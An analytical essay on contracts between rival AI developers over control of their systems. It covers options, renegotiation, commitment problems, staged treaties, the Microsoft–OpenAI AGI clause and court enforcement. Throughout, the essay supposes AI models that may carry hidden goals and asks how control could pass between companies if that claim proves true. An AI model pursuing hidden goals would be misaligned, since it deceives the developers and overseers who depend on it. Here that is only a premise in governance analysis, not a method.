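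An option lets one party decide later whether to accept a fixed offer. For example, a buyer might pay $100 for the right to buy a piece of land for $5,000 within 30 days. A and B could use an option to avoid having to prove F. Suppose control is worth $3 billion to A if F is true and $1 billion if F is false, and the reverse for B. B starts with control and pays A $1 billion, and A may later buy control for $2 billion. A will buy if F is true, since control is then worth $3 billion to it, and decline if F is false. When F is 50 percent likely, A expects 1 + ½ × (3 − 2) = $1.5 billion and B expects −1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = $1.5 billion. This matches the original deal, and no arbiter has to decide whether F is true. The option also works if F is half true, since control is then worth $2 billion to both and it hardly matters who has it.

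The option fails if the system is much more valuable than expected. If control turned out to be worth $30 billion in a developer's favored state and $10 billion in the other, A would buy it for $2 billion even if F was false. An independent appraiser could set the price instead, but would need to understand the new system. A would also need to be able to tell whether F was true and afford the price.

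Impossibility doctrines release parties from a contract after a drastic change that they had assumed wouldn't happen. Courts apply them narrowly. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner must still deliver wheat at the agreed price when the closing of the Suez Canal lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. In another, though, a carrier may refuse to sail to a port because rebels are threatening to sink ships bound for it. International law has a similar doctrine for treaties, but O'Keefe cites a scholar who found that no party had ever relied on it successfully in court.

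These doctrines would be a poor remedy for A and B. If a new kind of system made the joint project pointless, a court might cancel their remaining duties, leaving them free to race. A and B could write their own force majeure clause for extraordinary events. Such clauses usually cover only events outside the control of the party relying on them, so B could not escape the deal by building the new system itself.

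Broad standards can keep a deal working through such changes. The contract could require whoever is in charge to use its best efforts to prevent harm from hidden goals, instead of listing precautions. That duty would still apply if F turned out to be half true, and it would cover systems that don't exist yet. But courts want something to measure those efforts against. One court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing industry had recognizable standards. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a new contract, because nothing showed what that required. There is no settled practice yet for detecting hidden goals, so A and B would have to name some benchmarks, such as the precautions both companies already take with their most capable models.

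A and B could also plan to renegotiate. A 1994 model contract for oil and gas exploration in Qatar required the parties to negotiate if new laws changed the contractor's finances, and to look for a solution that maintained "the economic equilibrium" of the agreement. A and B could likewise promise new talks if another kind of system replaced the one they had in mind, aiming to keep each developer's expected gain about the same. In international contracts, a duty to renegotiate generally requires the parties to make serious proposals, share relevant information and avoid changing the situation unilaterally during the talks. It doesn't usually require them to reach an agreement.

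If the developers cannot agree, an outsider can decide. O'Keefe compares experts, standing boards and arbitrators. An expert's decision is quick and hard to appeal, but the winner may have to go to court to enforce it. O'Keefe warns against naming the expert in advance, since that person may have retired or developed a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. It is better to name an organization that will choose the expert. Arbitration is more formal, and its awards are directly enforceable.

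A dispute board, usually three neutral experts, follows a project from the beginning. The parties can make its decisions binding until an arbitrator rules, which would be useful to A and B because somebody has to run the project during the dispute. Besides deciding whether F is true, the board would have to work out which arrangement best fits the original bargain when F is half true, or what a majority of votes should mean for a system that has no releases to vote on.

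### When flexible terms help the stronger side

Flexible terms may mostly benefit whichever developer is stronger when the gap appears. A company that controls the system can insist on its own reading of a broad standard, or prolong negotiations while it continues as before. It may also claim that a clear case is unclear. Suppose again that F has a 20 percent chance of being half true and that B keeps control if it is. If B could also pass off more than one in six of the cases where F is fully true as half true, A would expect less than 1 from the deal and refuse to sign.

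O'Keefe recognizes that in a planned renegotiation, one party may be unable to get terms as good as before if the other's alternatives have improved a lot since signing. O'Keefe's remedy is to agree in advance on a default that applies if the talks fail, such as a heavy payment by the stronger party. The default also makes a big difference in the running example. If control is split evenly whenever F is half true, A still gains from the deal unless B can pass off more than two thirds of the true cases as half true.

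Rigid terms are also risky, because the stronger developer can follow them to the letter after they have stopped protecting anyone. For example, B could respect A's votes on model releases while moving all the important work to a system that has no releases. How rigid each term should be probably depends on how well it will survive a change in technology. Payments, access to records and the default after failed talks can be quite rigid. The definition of control over a new kind of system has to be more flexible. A should want an independent board to decide that definition and to have the power to pause deployment until it does, because otherwise B could gain by waiting.

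## Renegotiation after the balance of power shifts

A and B may want to change even clear terms. Sometimes both want the change because a term would now hurt them both. At other times only one does, and it has become strong enough to leave the agreement if the other refuses.

### Threats that both sides would rather drop

Suppose developers A and B agree to divide 10,000 units of future resources evenly. To deter cheating, they promise to destroy their joint models if either breaks the deal, which would leave each with 1 unit. B then secretly trains a model of its own, and A finds out. Both would do better by agreeing to keep the joint models and share their value. If they bargain as equals, each gets 5,000 units, as much as B would have received for keeping the deal, and B also keeps whatever it gained by cheating. Since B can work this out in advance, the threat does not deter it.

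In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) concluded that a mechanism for revising a contract's terms can help fill its gaps, but that the parties' freedom to cancel the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits what the mechanism can do. This limit applies both to contracts that encourage investment and to contracts that share risk, as A and B's even split does.

A term is renegotiation-proof if the parties will never both prefer to replace it. This is true of a promise to give the cheater's share to the other developer, but not of the promise to destroy the models. If B cheats and A becomes entitled to all 10,000 units, A would lose from any change that returned some of them to B, so A will insist on the penalty. Penalties between A and B should therefore transfer value instead of destroying it.

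The even split is renegotiation-proof too, because any change that gives one developer more of the 10,000 units must give the other less. The split is at risk only if the leader can leave the agreement. If a court could hold both developers to it, one that had fallen behind could refuse to reopen it.

### What a shift in the odds costs

Hold-up usually follows an investment that leaves one side dependent on the other, as with the power plant beside the coal mine. Another classic example is the specialized dies that Fisher Body used to stamp car bodies for General Motors (Edlin and Reichelstein 1996). If its rival pulls ahead, a developer can become just as dependent without investing anything.

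Forethought's racing model, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, can show how much the developers might lose this way. Suppose A and B agree on 5,000 units each when their odds of winning are even and racing is worth only 100 units to each. The odds then shift to 95 to 5, with A and B equally likely to be the one ahead.

The leader now values racing as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 6,310 units, so it will abandon a deal that gives it 5,000 unless breaking the deal carries a large enough penalty. A penalty of about 2,170 units, owed only if the leader leaves and wins, would be just enough to keep it in. The other developer values racing at only about 1.6 units, so it would accept much worse terms to avoid a race.

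If they divide the remaining surplus of about 3,689 units equally, the leader gets about 8,150 and the other about 1,850. Before the odds move, each developer has an even chance of getting either amount. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth about 3,880 units, the square root of the two amounts' product.

| What happens at 95 to 5 | Leader gets | Other gets | Value to each at the start |
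|---|---|---|---|
| The even split holds | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Leader gets just enough to stay | 6,310 | 3,690 | 4,825 |
| They divide the surplus equally | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| They reach the Nash bargaining solution | 9,378 | 622 | 2,415 |
| Leader takes the whole surplus | 9,998 | 1.6 | 126 |
| They never had a deal | 10,000 or 1 | 1 or 10,000 | 100 |

If the developers divide the surplus equally, each loses 1,120 of the 4,900 units it would gain from a deal that held, or about 23 percent. The loss may be larger, because the developer that is behind has much more to fear from a breakdown. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model, accounts for this by maximizing the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Under this model, each developer loses more than half of the gain.

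Signing is still better than racing in every row. Neither developer would accept new terms worse than its fallback at the time. A developer that doesn't know whether it will lead values an even chance of the two fallbacks at 100 units, the same as racing today. So the prospect of renegotiation greatly reduces the deal's value but doesn't eliminate it.

### What could make the loss larger

These figures are based on A and B renegotiating only once. If the odds then moved to 99 to 1, the leader would value racing at 9,120 units and want to leave the new deal as well. Dividing the surplus equally again would give the leader about 9,560 units and the other developer 440, which would reduce the value at the start to about 2,050. If the leader can keep reopening the terms until it has won, the original deal is worth no more than racing.

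The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. Suppose the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser keeps 1,000. Racing at even odds is then worth the same to each developer as a certain 3,000, while a deal to split the total evenly gives each 5,000. If the odds shift to 95 to 5 and the developers renegotiate, dividing the surplus equally gives the leader about 8,470 and the other 1,530. At the start, when neither knows who will lead, that prospect is worth about 3,600 to each, so renegotiation removes 70 percent of the gain from the deal. With linear utility, the deal offers no gain over racing, so there is none to remove.

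Finally, the example assumes that the deal itself doesn't change the odds. If B closes its own training program to join A's project, it weakens its fallback. B could then end up worse off than if it had never signed, which is the kind of hold-up the owner of the dies has to worry about.

### Why the stronger side can't promise restraint

In the example, the developers always replace the old deal with a new one. They may fail to reach a new deal if one of them foresees the shift in power. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. One reason he gave is that they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that they can't commit to keeping a settlement, even when they know everything about each other.

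Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, and each values next year's benefit at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. War costs each state 1, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The states are evenly matched today, but from next year one of them will have an 80 percent chance of winning. It can then demand 90 percent of the benefits, because the declining state would expect no more than the remaining 10 percent from fighting.

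Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can expect only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 from peace. War today is worth ½ × 10 − 1 = 4 to the declining state, so it attacks. The rising state also gets 4, although an even division forever would have given each state 5. The rising state would promise that division today, but nothing would make it keep the promise next year.

Fearon stressed that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. The declining state has a commitment problem too, because it can't bind itself to fight next year instead of accepting 10 percent. If it could, the rising state couldn't profitably make that demand. Fearon saw some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A Russian promise not to push too hard in the Balkans would have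 been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting today, M₁′ what the rising state can secure next year, δ the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and T the total. Bargaining fails if

δM₁′ − M₁ > T − (M₁ + M₂).

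The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding a fight. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so the states fight. Whether states fight therefore depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Among very patient states, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning leads to war.

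*Forethought's* argument that neither side can expect its odds to improve doesn't rule this out, because it is about the odds of winning in the end. Fearon's argument is about the odds of winning a fight that started today, which everyone may expect to change. Suppose A and B would have even odds in a race that starts now, but A will have a 95 percent chance in a race that starts next year, after its new data center opens. If the loser keeps 1,000 units, B values racing now at 3,000 and expects only about 1,530 from renegotiating next year, so it leaves the deal and races. If the loser keeps only 1 unit, B values racing now at 100 and would rather wait and renegotiate, which it expects to yield 1,850. B is therefore more likely to leave early when the loser would keep a lot.

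Governments could react more violently than companies. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

Powell also showed that indivisible stakes don't explain why two sides fail to agree. If they can't divide something, such as the decision to release a model, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight and avoid the losses from fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. In another of Powell's models, a faction that controls a state prefers war to a settlement that would be better for the state, because victory would help the faction stay in power. An executive whose job depended on winning the race might likewise reject a deal that was good for the company.

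### Agreements in stages

A and B could reduce how long they need to trust one another by agreeing on only the next few years. Forethought suggests that an initial deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage from a bad deal. Forethought cites the precedent of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), signed by twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and this may have made the treaty possible.

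The Antarctic Treaty's review clause has caused little trouble, and the treaty went 60 years without a formal amendment. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a review conference could have opened the way for countries to withdraw, but nobody called one when it became possible in 1991. Members instead signed a protocol that year banning mining indefinitely, three years after finalizing an agreement that would have allowed regulated mining.

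The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that a country may request a review of the Antarctic mining ban from 2048, but that no change to the ban could take effect until all 26 of the original decision-making countries had implemented it. Many people believe that the ban expires that year, but ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, by a coalition of conservation groups, notes that neither the treaty nor the protocol has a termination date. However, Daily Maverick (2025) reports that American negotiators insisted on a clause that would allow withdrawal from 2048 onward.

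Antarctica is thus a precedent for a review, in which the old terms continue if talks fail, rather than for an expiry date. If the odds between A and B are 80 to 20, the leader values racing at about 1,585 units, so it can't credibly threaten to leave a continuing deal that gives it 5,000. If the deal expires, the two bargain from their fallbacks, and an equal split of the surplus gives the leader 5,789. An expiry date therefore lets a developer benefit from a lead even when the lead is too small to make leaving a permanent deal worthwhile.

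Forethought raises the objection that if both sides know when a staged agreement will end, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the agreement may unravel before that date. With the same figures, a developer that improved its odds from 80 to 95 percent just before expiry would gain about 2,365 units. A random end date would make a last-minute sprint harder to time, but each developer would still want to be ahead throughout. A review that keeps the old terms in place is safer, at least while neither side is far enough ahead to leave the agreement. The Antarctic example can't show what happens once one side is that far ahead, because no country could have used a head start there to overrule all the others.

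### Limiting how far the balance can move

The developers could also try to prevent a large lead. If losing would leave a developer with 1 unit, the even split holds until one side's chance of winning passes 92 percent, so they only need to prevent a very large lead. Forethought proposes that rivals grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single violation can be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used a related method, limiting defenses so that the United States and the Soviet Union each remained vulnerable to the other.

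Retaliation can't protect a party that one violation would eliminate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim would be dead and unable to retaliate, however long the two had expected to live near each other. A limit on computing power might also miss a lead that came from a better training method, which a company could develop secretly.

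Keeping the balance may also be expensive. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". Developers that had to match each other's spending every year could face a similar temptation, particularly if one had less money.

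### Transferring resources early

A and B could hand over part of what they owe before either pulls ahead. Suppose each receives some units at the start that the other can never take back, and they later bargain over the rest at 95 to 5 and divide the surplus equally.

| Secure units for each | Leader's final total | Other's final total | Value at the start | Value at the start if they race for the rest |
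|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8,474 | 1,526 | 3,596 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 | 7,229 | 2,771 | 4,476 | 4,330 |

A small transfer makes the renegotiated deal worse. With 1,000 units already secured, the leader has less to fear from racing and can demand more. But the transfer also makes a breakdown much less harmful, and if each developer secures 2,500 units, it has most of the benefit of the deal whatever happens later. However, the developers would need something to transfer, and much of the wealth they are bargaining over doesn't exist yet. A winner that could overrule all rivals might also be able to take back anything it had handed over.

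It may be better to transfer the sources of power themselves. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A could likewise give B part of its new data center. If this kept A's chance of winning below 92 percent, the even split would survive without further concessions. A would have to commit to this before it pulled ahead, because once it had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would rather keep the data center and renegotiate.

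Transfers can also backfire if they put the recipient in a position to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which a series of concessions avoids war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but fighting can break out if one concession, such as a strategic mountain pass, changes it abruptly. By this reasoning, computing power is fairly safe to transfer because A can hand it over a little at a time. Giving B a copy of A's best model is riskier, because B would gain the whole capability at once and A couldn't take it back.

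## A real case: the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that made rights over AI technology depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rewrote the contract several times without settling whether it had, and in April 2026 they dropped the AGI condition.

### The clause of 2019

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed a lot of money for computing power. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

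Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI reached AGI, though accounts differ on the extent. According to Willison, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* describes a narrower right for OpenAI to limit Microsoft's access to future technology. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities.

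This deal had the same basic form as A and B's. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models unless AGI arrived, in which case OpenAI would decide who could use them. Both sides could gain because they cared about different outcomes. Microsoft wanted products to sell in a normal market, while OpenAI wanted the freedom to act as it chose if its technology became extraordinary. Microsoft may also have thought AGI was so remote that it was giving up very little.

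The clause's trigger was vague. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", which is almost the same as the definition in OpenAI's Charter. A contract needs a more precise definition than a charter does, because a court may have to apply it. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 percent of occupations, but those occupations pay only 45 percent of all wages. It is AGI if "most" refers to occupations, but not if it refers to wages. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average worker or an expert.

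OpenAI had a stake in whether AGI was declared, and it also made that decision. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* describes a clause that only OpenAI could trigger, and *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* specifies that the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, reports that some Microsoft executives objected to the clause in 2019 because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it anyway because the company was so far behind in AI.

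A clause that might not stand up in court can still be worth a lot. Suppose access to OpenAI's later models is worth $50 billion to Microsoft, and there is a 20 percent chance that a court would uphold an early declaration of AGI. The threat of a declaration then costs Microsoft an expected $10 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to remove the clause. The threat becomes more serious as Microsoft builds more of its business on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

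Microsoft had some informal influence over the people who could invoke the AGI clause. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and OpenAI later appointed one person he had suggested. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice. Nothing in GeekWire's account suggests that the AGI clause motivated this advice, but a company that depends on a rival's board to interpret a contract has an obvious interest in who sits on that board.

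### A test based on profit

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted a more measurable definition in 2023. Willison quotes a news report based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) called this a difficult task for a company that was far from making a profit.

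This test protected Microsoft's investment much better than the original definition did, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning enough to pay its early investors in full. But profits are a poor measure of whether a system outperforms people at most work. A company could earn $100 billion from a fairly limited product with a billion users, or build a far more capable system and earn little because competitors force prices down.

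The test was also less objective than an audited figure, because it reportedly depended on how much OpenAI's systems could earn rather than how much they had already earned. Someone would have had to forecast future prices, costs and competition. If OpenAI's board made that forecast, it could have declared AGI well before Microsoft received its money.

The threshold might have risen over time. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. A footnote mentioned a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return within four years. If the definition of AGI was tied to what investors were owed, the profit OpenAI needed to reach would have grown every year. The companies never published the 2023 terms, so it is unclear whether the contract worked this way.

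### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 each company wanted something that required the other's consent. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and Jin reported that Microsoft could veto any major funding decision that diluted its stake. The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own through 2030. Microsoft wanted either to remove the AGI clause or to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. This was a hold-up problem in both directions, since neither company could get the consent it needed from anyone else.

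In September, the companies signed a nonbinding memorandum, which Microsoft (2025) announced without giving terms. OpenAI (2025) published the main points of the final agreement on October 28. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

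Some terms of the agreement still depended on whether AGI had been reached, but OpenAI could no longer decide that alone. Any declaration "will now be verified by an independent expert panel". Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

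Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below computing limits much larger than the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out that Microsoft could now work with OpenAI's competitors and had begun buying AI from Anthropic the month before.

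These changes made the trigger fairer and much less important. A declaration under the old clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models, whereas now Microsoft would keep the models and lose its exclusive rights, the research methods and its share of revenue. In the earlier example, where access is worth $50 billion, suppose $40 billion comes from using the models and $10 billion from the other benefits. Even a declaration that was certain to stand would then cost Microsoft only $10 billion, the same as the expected cost of the old clause, which carried a 20 percent chance of losing the full $50 billion.

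The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the announcement gave nobody a way to make OpenAI declare it. That may not have seemed a serious problem, because a verified declaration would free OpenAI from sharing its revenue. A declaration would also have helped Microsoft in one way, by ending the computing limits. The announcement described the trigger differently for different terms. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence", the computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI, and the research rights until the panel verified it. If the panel had taken a year to decide, the companies might have disagreed about which rights applied in the meantime, unless the full contract was more precise.

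The panel might also have struggled to reach a decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed its members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they didn't share a definition. The Decoder reported in another article that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. The new agreement improved the procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived, but no public evidence shows that it clarified what would count as AGI.

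### From an event to dates and caps

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Azure. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to make clear that the two companies' contract still applied. They wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but didn't give the definition. They also confirmed that Azure was the exclusive provider of stateless APIs for OpenAI's models. An API lets other companies' software use a model, and a stateless one keeps no memory of earlier requests.

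The companies soon negotiated again, over cloud sales rather than AGI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud might violate the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies had revised their agreement at least three times since the start of 2025.

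OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on April 27, six months after the agreement that created the panel. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
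| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20 percent of revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Some products, but API access mostly on Azure | All products |

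Willison, The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft all concluded that the AGI clause was gone. That is the natural reading, but the announcement doesn't mention the research rights or the computing limits, so the unpublished contract could still refer to AGI.

Each company received part of what it would have had if the AGI question had been settled in its favor. OpenAI had been due to escape Microsoft's exclusive rights once AGI arrived, but instead escaped them immediately. Microsoft had risked losing its payments as soon as the panel verified AGI. It now keeps them through 2030 regardless, in return for giving up any payments after that. GeekWire cites a report that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

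Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $8 billion a year from the start of 2026. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have received $16 billion if the panel verified AGI after two years and $80 billion if it took ten. Under the April terms, it would receive $38 billion in either case. The April terms are better for Microsoft if verification would have come within four years and nine months, and worse if later. Because the payments no longer depend on when AGI is verified, neither company has a reason to exaggerate or play down what a model can do in order to change them.

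### Whether the clause failed

The clause failed if its purpose was to keep AGI out of commercial hands. Microsoft now has a license through 2032 to OpenAI's models and products, however capable they become. Fortune (2025) reported that several nonprofits had campaigned against the October restructuring because they thought OpenAI had drifted from its mission and put shipping products ahead of safety. The clause's history supports the first part of that complaint. In 2019 the contract reserved the most powerful technology for OpenAI, whose mission was to benefit humanity, and OpenAI later gave up that protection in a commercial negotiation.

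The public was supposed to benefit from the clause but wasn't a party to the contract. When both companies wanted to change the clause, no third party could use the contract itself to stop them. If A and B want a term to protect outsiders, they should probably give an outside party the right to veto changes to it.

The clause may still have given OpenAI leverage. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* noted that the power to declare AGI could help OpenAI leave or renegotiate the contract. Microsoft had been trying to get rid of the clause, and in October OpenAI secured support for its restructuring while giving up most of the clause's force. But it is hard to tell how much the clause contributed, because Microsoft owned a large share of OpenAI and had its own reasons to want the company to raise money. Microsoft also received the Azure contract, longer rights and permission to compete, so OpenAI evidently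 conceded a lot in the agreement as a whole.

The threat had another weakness, because declaring AGI would have started a fight with OpenAI's largest outside shareholder and main supplier of computing power. Making the threat was less risky for OpenAI than carrying it out. The clause was probably most useful while Microsoft couldn't be sure whether the board would declare AGI.

A change in commercial aims best explains the timing of the April revision. OpenAI had once avoided building a product because it would distract from research. By 2026 it wanted to sell its products on every major cloud, and exclusivity with Microsoft stood in the way. Microsoft also wanted alternatives to OpenAI. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described its effort to build leading models of its own. Even so, in August, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's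 AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings suggesting that about 70 percent of its AI revenue came from OpenAI.

The October agreement, along with commercial aims, helps explain why the companies dropped the AGI condition when they could have changed only the cloud terms. That agreement had already separated AGI from access to the models, so once Microsoft gave up exclusivity, the AGI condition mainly determined when some payments and research rights would end. A date could settle that more simply than a disputed definition and an untested panel. The companies said they wanted certainty and greater predictability.

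### How far the case applies to rivals

Microsoft and OpenAI were partners before they were rivals, which made renegotiation easier. Microsoft owns a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, so it indirectly loses about 27 cents of every dollar it takes from OpenAI. A and B own no part of each other, so neither has this reason for restraint. Microsoft and OpenAI also had many other things to trade, such as cloud contracts and shares, so they could settle a dispute about AGI by making concessions on something else.

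The contract mostly divided licenses and money. Losing its license would have hurt Microsoft, but OpenAI controlled its own models and never had to hand a working system to a competitor that wanted to shut it down. Neither company had a lead so large that it could ignore the other. The AGI clause is therefore weak evidence of what B would do if F turned out to be true while B was running the joint project.

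Both companies could also go to court, and the prospect of a lawsuit may have encouraged them to settle. No judge had to decide what the AGI clause meant. Musk's lawsuit made the contract public, but that case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information reports that the judge told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

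The panel never ruled on a declaration. It might have reached a sensible decision that both companies accepted, or split over the word "most" while OpenAI withheld payments.

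## Whether a court would enforce the deal

Suppose F, the claim about hidden goals, turns out to be true while B is running the joint project, but B refuses to hand over control and A sues. No court has decided a case like this, and Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract before any judge had to interpret its AGI clause. Judging by disputes over drug licenses and company sales, A has a reasonable chance of winning damages. Control would be harder to win, and A could lose altogether if B shows that the deal broke competition law.

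### Whether the terms are certain enough

American courts enforce a contract only if its terms let them decide whether someone has broken it and what remedy to give. A promise that B will "give A control if F is true" might fail this test, because a judge would have to work out what control means and how anyone could establish F. A and B would be much safer with a clause that requires a named panel to rule on F by a certain date and, if the panel finds F true, requires B to transfer specific votes, model files and computing accounts. The judge would then only have to check how the panel had ruled and whether B had complied.

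Even an unfinished deal can have some legal force. In 2006 SIGA Technologies, which was short of money, agreed to negotiate in good faith with PharmAthene over a license for its smallpox drug, along the lines of a two-page term sheet. The drug's prospects then improved, and SIGA asked for $100 million upfront instead of the $6 million in the term sheet. Delaware's courts found that SIGA had acted in bad faith and awarded PharmAthene $113 million plus interest, but not the drug itself. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 2015. If A and B promised to renegotiate along the lines of their original bargain, the stronger side could therefore owe large damages if it ignored those terms.

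### Money instead of control

Courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding the injured party enough money to leave it as well off as if the other had performed. This suits A badly, because A wanted control to slow down and repair the models, which might not have earned it anything. Suppose F is true and control is worth $3 billion to A and $1 billion to B, but A can prove only $200 million in lost profits. B can keep the system, pay the damages and still be $800 million better off than if it had complied. A would be $2.8 billion worse off by its own valuation.

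The developers could instead fix the damages in the contract. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the loss is hard to measure and the sum is a reasonable estimate of it, but not if the sum is a punishment. Damages of $3 billion would make B comply, but B would call them a penalty, and A would have to persuade a judge that a loss of safety can be worth $3 billion to a company.

A would rather have an order for specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised. Courts grant these orders when money isn't an adequate substitute, often because the thing in dispute is unique. In 2001 a Delaware judge ordered Tyson Foods to go through with its purchase of the meatpacker IBP. In 2022 Twitter asked for a similar order against Elon Musk, who completed his $44 billion purchase of the company before the trial.

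Each of those buyers had to complete a single transaction, while A might need B's cooperation for years. A judge could order B to transfer shares or copies of the models. But courts don't force people to work for a particular employer, so B's engineers could leave, and A might then be unable to repair the system safely.

A ruling could also come too late. Twitter got a trial date about three months after it sued, but other commercial disputes take years, and by then B might have deployed the system and replaced it with a better one. A should ask for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would keep B from deploying the system until the case ends. A would have to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. That is far easier if a panel has already ruled on F than if the judge has to weigh the science within weeks.

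### What directors can sign away

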